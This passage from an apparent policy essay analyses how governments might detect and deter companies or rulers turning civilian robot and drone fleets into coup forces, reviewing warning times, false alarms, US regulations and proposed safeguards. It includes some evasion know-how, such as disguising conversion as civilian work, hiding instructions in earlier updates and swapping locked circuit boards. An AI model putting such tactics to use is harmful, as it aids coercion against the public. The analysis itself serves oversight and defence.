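Humanoids still have few uses, civilian or military. Like nuclear technology, unarmed humanoids are therefore isolated enough that governments might accept close inspection, even though military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart. If makers ship half a million a year by 2030, as IDC forecasts, humanoids could join drones in the dead zone. So international limits might be easier to agree on now than in 2030, although governments have less reason to want limits while the robots can do so little.

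### A government watching its own companies

The theory is about governments watching each other. Distinguishability matters just as much when a government watches a domestic company, because an unarmed drone looks the same to a local police officer as to a foreign inspector.

Integration matters much less for domestic supervision. Foreign inspections are dangerous mainly because an enemy could learn what to attack. A government's own inspectors do not normally create that danger, though they may leak trade secrets, and a government does not need a treaty to enter a factory on its own territory. Governments routinely register cars and license drivers, even though motor vehicles are in the dead zone for treaties. Domestic supervision of robots might therefore still be possible if states failed to agree on international limits.

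Some kinds of monitoring are harder at home than abroad. A state can spy on a rival without a warrant, but in most democracies it needs one to search a company or read its messages. The head of state who receives the inspectors' reports could also be the person seeking power. A list of every large fleet, its location and who can update its software would be very useful to a ruler who planned to seize the robots.

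Monitoring AI training raises a similar problem. In *Proving the Negative*, Mark Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues that better tools for analysing data expose more violations but also more secrets, so the inspected side may hand over less. He wants monitoring systems that reveal whether somebody is complying and as little else as possible. For a robot fleet, that might mean sharing a record of who approved each software update but not the robots' camera footage.

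The original theory applies again if the manufacturer is abroad. American officials can take apart an imported Chinese humanoid robot, but they need China's consent to inspect the factory that made it, and China would have good reasons to refuse.

### The warning-time test

Warning time runs from the first distinctive sign of conversion until the force is ready to use. A sign that is equally common in honest companies does not count, even if it looks obvious in hindsight.

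Conversion to military use will finish before others can respond if the warning time is shorter than the combined time needed to detect a sign of preparation and act on it.

The IAEA already uses a similar idea in nuclear inspections. It estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb, and uses that estimate to set how quickly its inspectors must be able to detect a theft. Plutonium metal would take seven to ten days, plutonium in used reactor fuel one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three to twelve months.

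These estimates assume that the state has already built the necessary plants, tested its methods and made every other part of the bomb. A government estimating how fast a robot company could convert should be equally cautious and assume that the company has already done whatever it could do unseen, such as writing the software.

Two invented cases show how the test works. In one, a founder sends several thousand unarmed humanoids to stand at the entrances of government buildings. The software is ready, so the first distinctive sign comes when the robots leave their usual sites without the customers' permission, a day before they are in place.

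In the other case, a company arms its delivery drones. It spends three months adapting the drones and their radios for combat, and three more obtaining and fitting explosives. If it tests the drones in mock attacks from the first week, the warning time is the full six months. But if the first three months of work have a civilian explanation, such as making the drones more reliable in bad weather, the explosives are the first distinctive sign.

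| Case | Warning time | Time to detect | Time to act | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Unarmed humanoids | 1 day | 12 hours | 2 days | Government late by 1.5 days |
| Unarmed humanoids, with a response planned beforehand | 1 day | 4 hours | 8 hours | Government early by 12 hours |
| Armed drones, combat tests from the start | 6 months | 2 months | 3 months | Government early by 1 month |
| Armed drones, first half looks civilian | 3 months | 2 months | 3 months | Government late by 2 months |

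In the first row, better detection would not be enough, because the government needs two days to act and would have only one even if it noticed the preparation at once. It has to plan the response in advance, for example by deciding who may order a shutdown of mobile networks and who will telephone the customers.

A delay also matters less there than it would with armed drones, because police can still carry the humanoids away on the third day. Delay would be most dangerous if the plotters needed only one day to convince the army that they had won.

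In the last row, arming the drones still takes the company six months, but half of that time passes before anyone has grounds for alarm. Preparation of this kind can defeat a government that would easily have stopped the same conversion if all of it had been visible.

How long a government needs to act also depends on which sign it finds. Three months may be realistic if the government has to argue in court about surplus drones. If police found a delivery company's store of explosives, they could probably get a warrant the same day. If detection still took two months but action took only one week, the government in the last row would be about three weeks early.

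### Distinctive and ambiguous signs

A sign is distinctive if it is far more common in companies that are converting than in honest ones. Weapons and explosives are the most distinctive, because a parcel delivery company has no ordinary use for them. Combat testing is nearly as distinctive, at least when a company practises hitting targets or overpowering people. Testing drones against radio interference is much less distinctive, because delivery drones meet interference in any large city.

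Spare capacity is an ambiguous sign of preparation. A company planning to turn its robots to military use might stockpile them, but an honest company might also have a stockpile because it built robots before finding buyers, which is a real risk for humanoid makers in 2026. Central control is also ambiguous, because manufacturers normally keep the ability to update their machines.

Security contracts are harder to judge. A company that guards shopping centres has a good reason to teach its robots to stand at doors, recognise intruders and refuse to let people through. Those are most of the skills that a power seeker would want from an unarmed fleet. Teaching them early would make it faster to convert the robots to military use later, without revealing any plan to do so.

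If the company also supplies armed robots to the army, having weapons no longer distinguishes preparation from ordinary business. Inspectors then have to ask how many weapons the company has, where they are and who can give them orders. They could borrow a method from nuclear inspectors, who guard against the gradual removal of small amounts of material by checking whether recorded quantities add up. This could work for explosive charges, which can be counted, but not for software, which a company can copy without anything going missing.

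Ambiguous signs of preparation tend to appear years before a force is ready, and distinctive ones in the last months or days. A government that waits for certainty loses most of its warning time, but acting on the early signs will mostly mean acting against honest companies. Unarmed coercion may produce no distinctive sign until the robots start to move.

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments manage behaviour instead of limiting capabilities. They acknowledge that a government can then respond only after the damage is done. This is a bigger problem for a coup than for most violations, because the government that should respond may have fallen. A rule about behaviour would therefore have to cover earlier acts, such as moving customers' robots without permission or testing weapons without a licence.

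### False alarms among a thousand companies

Even a fairly good sign will mostly point to honest companies if conversions are rare, as the example of Alder, Birch and Cedar showed. A government can reduce this problem by checking in two stages.

Suppose a country has 1,000 robot companies and one of them is converting. The regulator first flags any company with a large unsold stock of robots that it can still command. Nine in ten converting companies would have such a stock, but so would one in ten honest ones. The regulator can therefore expect to flag about 100 honest companies, and will probably flag the converting one too. The chance that any particular flagged company is converting is slightly under 1 per cent.

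Investigators then check the flagged companies for weapons, explosives and combat tests. Suppose they would find such evidence at six in ten converting companies and one in 1,000 honest ones. If they find it at a flagged company, the chance that the company is converting is about 84 per cent, enough to justify a police search.

However, the two checks together catch a converting company only 54 per cent of the time. The company might not show the first sign, or might not yet have bought anything incriminating. Repeating the checks would help, but only if the company stayed detectable for long enough. Each check also takes time, which is included in detection time in the warning-time test.

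The calculation treats the two signs as independent, and it depends heavily on how rare conversions are. Nobody knows the rate, since no robot company has yet tried to overthrow a government. If one company in 100,000 were converting, a company that failed both checks would have only a 5 per cent chance of being guilty. That would still justify questions and perhaps a search, but not closing the company.

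The response should depend on the strength of the evidence. If each investigation took two people a month, 100 investigations would occupy about 17 investigators for a year, a small cost for a national government. Shutting 100 honest factories to stop one dishonest founder would cost far more and would probably end public support for the checks.

The acceptable number of false alarms cannot be calculated. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven, because instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Daley points out that neither number came from a scientist. Each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government could tolerate. Opponents of supervising the robot and drone industries could present every false alarm as proof that supervision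 does not work, and its most anxious supporters could say the same of every imaginable way to evade it.

### When nobody acts on the warning

Detection changes nothing if no one is willing and able to act on it. Fred Iklé, a researcher at RAND, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection will not deter a violator unless he fears that the consequences will outweigh what he gains.

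Iklé was particularly doubtful about responses that merely restore the earlier situation. Roberts (2001) explains in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* that a violator who faces only that kind of response may think he has little to lose, since he gains if he isn't caught and is no worse off if he is. A founder who only had to surrender his explosives would be in that position, because he would still have the factory, the fleet and the chance to try again.

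Iklé therefore wanted violators to expect a response that left them worse off. Such a threat works less well against a coup. A power seeker already risks prison if he fails and expects to control the courts if he succeeds, so a longer sentence may not worry him much. He would worry more about the chance of failing, which depends on how quickly the government can stop his machines.

Roberts found that in the four decades after Iklé wrote, governments had built many new institutions for dealing with violations but often lacked the will to use them. Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian states took little interest in Iraq's weapons, because neither group felt directly threatened. The equivalent at home might be an economics ministry that sees a robot company mainly as a source of jobs, or a provincial governor who does not expect a coup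 in the capital to affect the province.

Disputed evidence makes inaction easier. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, but failed to persuade many friendly governments. Roberts adds that other governments sometimes find it more convenient to dispute American evidence than to join in punishing anyone. Almost every early sign of military preparation at a robot company has an innocent explanation, so an official who would rather not act will always have grounds to dispute the evidence.

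Under the test, no amount of warning is enough for a government that is unwilling to act, because its time to act has no limit. Germany's neighbours had eight years of warning. Detection is still needed, though, because even a willing government fails if it learns too late. Daley writes that a system which discovers a forbidden AI training run only after somebody has copied the finished model provides "information, not a warning". He recommends that the parties agree in advance what counts as a serious breach and how they will respond. A government could do this for its own robot companies before any of them came under suspicion, when officials would not yet have to choose between a popular employer and doubtful evidence.

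A warning can also reach people outside the government. Customers who learn that a company is moving robots without permission can lock theirs away, and suppliers can stop deliveries. If the head of state is the one seeking power, these people, along with judges, legislators and army officers, may be the only ones willing to act. They would need to receive the warning directly, because a report sent only to the head of state's office would alert him that his preparations had been noticed.

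## What present rules would detect, and proposals to close the gaps

Governments already regulate robots and drones, and some of those rules might give early warning. Most of the rules apply when a machine crosses a border, takes off or carries a weapon. To see when each would first affect a company, suppose that Birch, the firm whose founder secretly plans to turn on the government, is American. By year five it has made 30,000 humanoids and 20,000 delivery drones in the United States, mostly from American parts. It has sold some and kept the rest, and none is armed.

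### Export controls

The oldest controls on drones come from the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement that seven governments made in 1987 and 35 now follow. Its members normally refuse to export missiles or drones that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. They have more discretion over drones that can fly that far with a smaller load. The seven governments were concerned about nuclear weapons, and 500 kilograms was about the weight of a simple warhead. A delivery drone that carries a few kilograms across a city falls far below both limits, as do most of the small attack drones in Ukraine. The limits also apply to each aircraft separately, so exporting 20,000 small drones is no more restricted than exporting one.

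The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 governments coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods, covers smaller machines. Its list includes drones that can fly out of the operator's sight for an hour, or for half an hour if they can also take off and stay stable in strong gusts. Some of Birch's drones might qualify. The entry on robots covers machines built to work around explosive munitions, in heavy radiation or above 30,000 metres, so it excludes ordinary humanoids. Every member, including Russia, must agree to any change to the lists.

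China belongs to neither group but has its own controls. In October 2026 it published a draft list of 23 AI technologies, some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas but does not cover using one through a website or app, and it exempts technology already public. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters must register in advance until a final list takes effect.

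Export controls would apply to Birch only if it sold products abroad or shared controlled designs with foreigners. Officials would then ask mainly about the foreign buyer, though the licence application might also contain useful facts about a drone's range or resistance to jamming.

### American rules on foreign robots and drones

The most active American rules on robots apply to foreign robots. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has to approve most electronic devices before anyone can import or sell them, and it may not approve new models of anything on its Covered List of security risks. The list used to name particular companies. According to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026), the FCC then began adding whole categories of foreign products: drones and important drone parts in December 2025, household routers in March 2026, and mobile robots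 in July.

The robot category covers machines that move around, weigh more than 4.4 pounds (two kilograms), and have sensors, a network connection and software to control them. It includes humanoids, robot dogs and some vacuum cleaners, but not drones, connected cars or fixed factory arms, as K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) explains. People can keep the robots they have, and shops can keep selling models that already had approval. Federal agencies can still buy any robot, according to the FCC (2026).

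Security officials justified the listing partly by pointing to cases of remote control. In early 2026 researchers discovered a flaw that gave strangers access to thousands of household robots, including their cameras and maps of people's homes. A 2025 attack on Unitree robots could take over one machine and then search for others nearby. But already approved foreign robots may receive software updates until at least 1 January 2029, according to Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks*. Allowing updates is sensible because they repair security flaws, but it also leaves foreign manufacturers with their main means of controlling the robots.

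The listing does not apply to Birch. A robot counts as domestic if its maker assembles it in the United States and American parts make up more than 65 per cent of its cost. Birch still needs ordinary FCC approval for each model's radio, but the approval is the same whether Birch makes ten robots or a million.

A company whose robots contained too few American parts could ask the Pentagon for an exemption. It would have to give details of its corporate structure, investors, supply chain and manufacturing, and expect follow-up questions from officials, according to Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters*. It would also have to promise to move production to the United States, according to the law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* (2026). Officials would learn more about a robot company from this application than from any other import rule, but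 a company that buys enough American parts would not have to apply.

The FCC has also proposed banning the import and sale of already approved drones from nine companies, though owners could keep flying them (sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026)). A second proposal would do the same to foreign drones that the FCC classes as "military-grade", according to Pillsbury. Tom's Hardware's *FCC moves to ban LiDAR-equipped foreign drones from US* reports that features that could put a drone in this class include lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances), thermal cameras and the ability to fly in a swarm. But surveyors also use lidar and light shows need swarms, so these features don't easily separate military drones from civilian ones. The Allies had much the same trouble in 1922, when they tried to define a military aircraft by what it could do.

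American-made drones with enough domestic parts are exempt from the FCC's drone listing, although the Pentagon originally set that exemption to end on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq's *FCC Updates Covered List Based on DoW National Security Determination*).

The president has a separate power, under Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, to restrict imports that threaten national security. The Commerce Department began an inquiry into imported robots and industrial machinery in September 2025. *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 28 October 2026 President Trump accepted the department's finding that these imports were a threat, but imposed no tariffs. He ordered trade talks instead, and his negotiators must report within 180 days, by late April 2027. If the talks fail, he may impose tariffs or quotas, or set up a programme to encourage investment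 in American factories.

A similar inquiry into drones had led in August to the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Unmanned Aircraft Systems and Unmanned Aircraft Systems Components* (2026). The text in the Federal Register (2026) notes that cheap drones can badly damage far more expensive weapons and buildings.

All this would probably help Birch, because the rules keep out Chinese competitors and might eventually bring it public money. Birch would also justify building so many robots with the government's stated reason for the rules, which is that the country makes too few.

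### Flights, streets and weapons

The government would notice Birch's drones when they flew. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires a company to register every drone it flies commercially, at five dollars each. Most drones must also broadcast an identification signal, which anyone nearby can read with a phone. It gives the aircraft's position and, usually, the operator's. The FAA could see from the register that Birch had 20,000 drones, but not who could update their software. Birch would not have to register drones that it kept in a warehouse. It could also switch off the signal on the day of a coup, since aviation penalties would be unlikely to deter a founder attempting one.

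A rule that the FAA proposed in August 2025 for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight comes closer to supervising fleets. A company with a simple permit could have up to 100 delivery drones active, while a larger operator would need a certificate and be supervised more closely. The rule is meant to prevent crashes, but Birch would have to explain to officials how it controlled its fleet, perhaps years before it converted anything.

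Ground robots face fewer rules. American states register driverless cars individually but do not register humanoid robots. Some cities limit sidewalk delivery robots. In 2017, San Francisco capped them at three per company and nine citywide, but the caps applied only on sidewalks. Birch could keep 30,000 humanoids indoors without telling anyone.

The law becomes much stricter when a company acquires explosives. American companies need a federal licence or permit to buy them, and officials check the people who will handle them and inspect the storage sites. Anyone who makes a bomb or grenade without federal approval commits a crime, even if he never uses it. Since 2018 it has also been illegal to fly a drone with a dangerous weapon without the FAA's permission. These laws would apply to Birch only once it began to arm its drones, which in one of the earlier examples left three months of warning.

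Guns are easier to get. In many states a company could lawfully buy a large number of ordinary rifles, and no federal law appears to forbid mounting one on a ground robot. Flamethrowers are not firearms under federal law. In 2024 an Ohio company, Throwflame, began selling a robot dog with a flamethrower on its back for $9,420.

Every American state also has some kind of law against private armies. An Illinois law passed in 1879, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1886, forbade "any body of men whatever" outside the official militia to form a military company or parade with arms without the governor's licence. A prosecutor who charged Birch's founder under such a law would have to persuade a court that one man and 30,000 humanoids were a "body of men" and that they had arms.

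| Rule | Would it record the size of an unarmed domestic fleet? | When it would first apply to Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | No | Never, if it sells only at home |
| FCC Covered List | No | Never, if it uses enough American parts |
| Section 232 | No | When it imports parts, if the president restricts them |
| Drone registration | Yes, for drones that fly | Before its first commercial flight |
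| Remote identification | No, only drones in the air nearby | On its first flight |
| City limits on sidewalk robots | Only on pavements | When it asks to use a pavement |
| Explosives law | No | When it tries to buy or make explosives |
| Ban on armed drones | No | When an armed drone takes off |
| Private-militia laws | No | When armed people organise, and perhaps never |

Birch's 30,000 humanoids do not appear in any of these records. Other countries have different rules, and China's government knows a lot about its robot makers because it funds them and buys their products.

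### Missing numbers

A government would find little data on how many robots its companies have. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, told the Commerce Department's inquiry that estimating American demand for robots and their parts is "nearly impossible". Most sales are between private companies, which have no reason to publish them. CSET adds that the few organisations that collect figures, such as the International Federation of Robotics, have outsized influence on the debate.

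The federation's definition of a robot also excludes drones and driverless cars, both of which matter here. Some companies count warehouse robots as industrial robots and others do not, so two companies with identical fleets could honestly report different totals.

Company announcements can't replace an actual count of robots. CSET gives the example of Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, which said in 2011 that it would have a million robots in its factories by 2014. By 2016 it had 40,000. An official who believed the announcement would have overestimated the fleet by a factor of 25. A company that wanted to look smaller than it was could also understate its numbers.

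Checking a company's figures against its purchases would also be difficult. Robots have no standard list of parts, and most suppliers of motors, gears and batteries also sell to carmakers or aircraft companies. A battery maker might notice that a customer had doubled its order but not know whether the batteries were for robots or scooters.

Nobody publishes how many machines each manufacturer can still update, and this is the gap that matters most for a coup. Even perfect sales figures would not fill it, because two companies that had each sold 50,000 humanoids would look the same even if one could command nearly all of its robots and the other almost none.

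Robotics researchers get little guidance on any of this. Righetti and Boulanin point out that governments strictly regulate nuclear and biological research, and that biologists' preprint servers (websites for papers that journals have not yet reviewed) screen for dangerous material. Robotics has no comparable regulation, and most engineers never study dual use at university. Righetti and Boulanin want universities to teach it and funders to ask for risk assessments. They also suggest that owners of high-risk software check who wants it and why, as companies that make synthetic genes already do with their customers.

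These proposals would do little to stop Birch's founder, who would not publish his plans, but they might help indirectly. An engineer who had learned about dual use might be quicker to recognise a strange request, and the record of real cases of misuse that Righetti and Boulanin recommend would help investigators judge which signs to take seriously.

### The 2022 pledge

The robot makers' best-known attempt to regulate themselves was an open letter in October 2022. In it, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree promised not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others do so. They also promised to review customers' intended uses where possible, and called on governments to regulate. They did not object to the technology that states already used to defend themselves. The letter set no penalty for breaking these promises and named nobody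 to check compliance.

Two months before the pledge, a Russian exhibitor had shown a robot dog with a rocket launcher that seemed to be a Unitree model. Despite the pledge, the US Marines and China's army later armed robot dogs that also appear to have been Unitree models, and Ukrainian soldiers have tried modified ones for reconnaissance. Unitree denies that it authorised such changes, which may well be true, since its cheaper robots are easy to buy.

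Meanwhile other companies have gone into the business openly, including Foundation, the startup whose humanoids Ukraine tested, which never signed the letter.

A company can go further than a promise and use its terms of sale to ban customers from arming its robots, as Boston Dynamics does. Righetti and Boulanin note that it can then cut off a customer's updates, refuse further sales or sue. These penalties are useful against a customer who arms a robot, but a company can impose them only if it keeps some control over the robots it has sold, and a power seeker would want that control.

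Birch could sign the pledge and keep it for years, because only arming a machine would violate it. Birch could even assemble a large group of unarmed humanoids outside a ministry without violating it.

### Secure robots and specialised robots

Vermeer and colleagues have made the most detailed proposals for civilian robots, mainly with hijackers in mind. A robot would accept new software only while plugged into an authorised charging station, and wireless signals only from an authorised controller. It would broadcast its position and status, and keep away from sensitive places when it received a warning signal from a transmitter. If it malfunctioned, it would go somewhere safe and shut down.

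How well these measures work against an owner depends on who authorises the updates. Even if robots could be updated only by cable, Birch could update every working robot in an afternoon if it controlled the charging stations over the internet, because a robot like Unitree's G1 has to recharge after about two hours. If customers controlled the stations, the founder would lose much of his command over the robots he had sold. The burden on honest companies would be modest, because many robots return to a dock anyway. However, a robot that is out working when its maker discovers a security flaw would stay vulnerable until it came back.

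The warning transmitters look more useful. A parliament or court with its own transmitter could keep ordinary robots away from its doors without asking the manufacturer or the president. The founder could remove the receivers or write software that ignored them, but that work would slow the conversion of a fleet. The change would also be a distinctive sign of conversion, which an inspector could detect by testing a few robots against a transmitter.

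Vermeer and colleagues would require every robot to have a secure channel through which authorised people could take over if it malfunctioned or was hijacked. This measure becomes dangerous if the power seeker runs the government, because a president who chose the authorised people could use the channel to take over the fleet.

Vermeer and colleagues also want regulators to favour specialised robots, with only the parts their jobs require. A company would have to justify adding an arm, a faster motor or a more powerful computer. A hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. They worry most about robots that move freely, handle objects well and carry a computer able to run AGI. They suggest banning such robots from some sensitive places, and banning armed ones from civilian life altogether.

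Of all the proposals, this one would do most to prevent fleet conversion, because a software update cannot give a robot an arm. It would also remain the most effective under a bad government. A president who seized a million shelf-moving robots could use them for little besides warehouse work. He could order humanoids instead, but would have to wait for factories to build them.

Restricting general-purpose robots is also the most expensive proposal for honest companies. Customers want humanoids because one machine can do many jobs, and a small factory might never earn back the cost of five specialised robots. Vermeer and colleagues concede that few, if any, broad restrictions would leave competitiveness unharmed. They expect some companies to satisfy the wording of a ban while evading its purpose, and doubt that inspectors could keep up with so many machines. A country that acted alone might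 also lose the industry to its rivals, and a government that has just declared robot imports a threat would find that hard to accept.

Limiting the robot's own computer would also give whoever ran the data centre even tighter command of the fleet, because a robot that cannot operate on its own has to take instructions from a data centre. A lawful government could stop the robots by cutting the connection, but the operator would keep that command until it did. The limit would not weaken a head of state who controlled both the network and the company.

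### Locks inside drones

A hardware lock could make it harder to turn a civilian drone to military use. DJI tried a software lock over Iraq and Syria, but Islamic State got round it. A stronger lock would run on a separate, sealed processor and keep the motors from starting if somebody had changed the software or taken the drone outside an approved area.

The most developed design of this kind is for AI chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a small "guarantee processor" that would sit beside an AI chip in a tamper-resistant case. It could prove to outsiders what the chip had been doing, or enforce rules about what the chip could do next. If somebody tried to open the case, the device would disable itself.

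Much of Aarne and Petrie's work is about how rival countries could trust such a lock. A government might suspect that the designers had left a hidden weakness, so they suggest that the countries design the lock together and justify every choice, or that each supplies its own processor and the chip runs only when both agree. Inspectors would also watch the factories and test random samples. If they tested one device in a thousand, and a factory had slipped in 1,000 compromised ones, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one.

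A small drone is much less suited to a lock than an AI chip is. Advanced chips are expensive and come from a few factories. Aarne and Petrie think a system that added 10 per cent to the cost might still be acceptable. For a $400 drone, that would allow $40 for the processor, its sealed case and all the inspections. Many companies also make cheap flight controllers, so an owner might be able to replace the whole circuit board instead of breaking the lock.

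Suppose a worker needs ten minutes to replace the board in one drone. Replacing the boards in 20,000 drones would take 3,333 hours, or two weeks' work for 42 people. The delay would be short, but the founder would need 42 accomplices, and in the earlier example 40 had a 13 per cent chance of all keeping quiet. So the lock would make a secret conversion riskier as well as slower, unless robots did the work.

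Someone other than Birch would also have to supply the lock, because Birch could leave itself a way in. Whoever can change the approved area can ground every drone in the country. A head of state with that power could stop his opponents' drones and keep his own flying. Aarne and Petrie would guard against this by requiring several approvers to agree before the rules change.

### A register of fleets

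A register would be far cheaper. A government could require any company able to update more than, say, 1,000 mobile robots to report each year how many it had of each type, how many it had kept, and who could send them software. The FCC's definition of a mobile robot could be a starting point, but it would need separate categories for vacuum cleaners and humanoids. Otherwise, a company that makes robot vacuum cleaners would appear more dangerous than Birch.

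The register would weaken the premise that growth raises no alarm. Officials would need less time to detect a problem, and they would at least know which companies to ask about unsold stock. The register would not slow a conversion or reveal what Birch's founder was planning.

Honest companies already know most of these figures, so reporting them would probably take a few days of office work a year. They would worry mainly about rivals learning who their customers were. A dishonest company could under-report, and without standard parts lists, inspectors would find it hard to catch the company by looking at its purchases. They could instead compare its report with the number of robots that contacted its update servers.

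The register would help a ruler who planned to seize fleets, but its designers could reduce that risk. It does not need to contain addresses. The government could publish each company's totals, so that journalists and legislators had the same warning as ministers, and leave the confidential details with an auditor who answered to the legislature. A president could still demand those details, but he would have to do it openly or pressure the auditor.

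### Dividing control over updates

Requiring customers to approve updates, as suggested earlier, would weaken the assumption that the founder keeps command. A robot would accept new software only if both the manufacturer and the customer had signed it. Robots that the company kept for itself have no customer, so a third party, perhaps an insurer or an auditor, would have to hold the second signing key.

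Many customers would approve every update without reading it, as people do with their phones. The rule would therefore work better with a limit on how many robots a company can update each day. Suppose Birch has 100,000 humanoids in service by year seven and is allowed to update only 2 per cent of them a day. It would need four days to change the software in the 7,200 robots that might stand in for three battalions. In an earlier example, the government took two and a half days to notice unarmed humanoids on the move and act against them. The government would have time to respond here if somebody recognised the first batch of updates as hostile.

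The limit would be much weaker against a patient founder. He could hide the harmful instructions in an ordinary update months earlier and send only a short signal on the day of the attack. The customer's tests might miss the instructions, just as they might miss a secret loyalty.

Slow updates would also leave honest companies' robots exposed to hackers. K&L Gates reports that strangers could access as many as 7,000 household robots in early 2026. At 2 per cent a day, repairing them all would take 50 days. The rule would need an exception for urgent repairs, but a founder could try to pass off his own update as one, so an outside engineer would have to confirm that the emergency was real.

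The FCC already reviews some changes to robots in service. A foreign robot with an older approval cannot be given new hardware unless the agency grants a waiver, and it granted the first in October. The system was not designed to divide command and doesn't apply to American robots, but it shows that an agency can require approval for changes to a robot after its sale. The FCC has granted one waiver in three months, so an agency would need many more staff to do this for a whole industry.

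If the power seeker ran the government, a key held by a ministry would offer no protection, and he might order companies and customers to sign. But coercing 5,000 customers would be much harder than coercing one chief executive, and some customers would probably tell the press. Of the technical measures, requiring customers to sign would protect most evenly against a founder, a hijacker and a president.

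### A law on private robot forces

Legislators could also extend the old militia laws to cover machines. A law could forbid using large numbers of robots to detain people, block public buildings or carry weapons without a licence. It could also limit how many robots one company could use as guards. In 2023, Massachusetts legislators introduced a narrower bill, supported by Boston Dynamics, to ban arming robots.

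A licensing law would let the police act on preparations that are legal today, though it would not deter a founder who is ready to overthrow the government. Training 30,000 humanoids to hold a line against a crowd is not a crime. If it required a licence, doing it without one would be a distinctive warning sign, and a judge could issue a warrant in a day. This would weaken the premise that overseers would notice the preparations but be unable to act. The licensing requirement would also cover companies that train guard robots under security contracts.

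The law would cost farmers, shops and delivery companies almost nothing. Security companies and arms makers would need licences, and they are used to that. Vermeer and colleagues go further in one respect and would consider banning factories that make and deliver hazardous materials without human workers, unless the benefits justify the risk. Such a ban would keep some people in the jobs where their refusal to take part would do the most good.

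A president could license a friendly company or his own guards, so the legislature should have to approve any large force. The same limit should apply when the government borrows or seizes civilian robots for police work. A president might ignore the law, and the courts might be too slow to stop him. But the engineers he ordered to send out the robots would know the order was illegal, and so would the police who came to force them.
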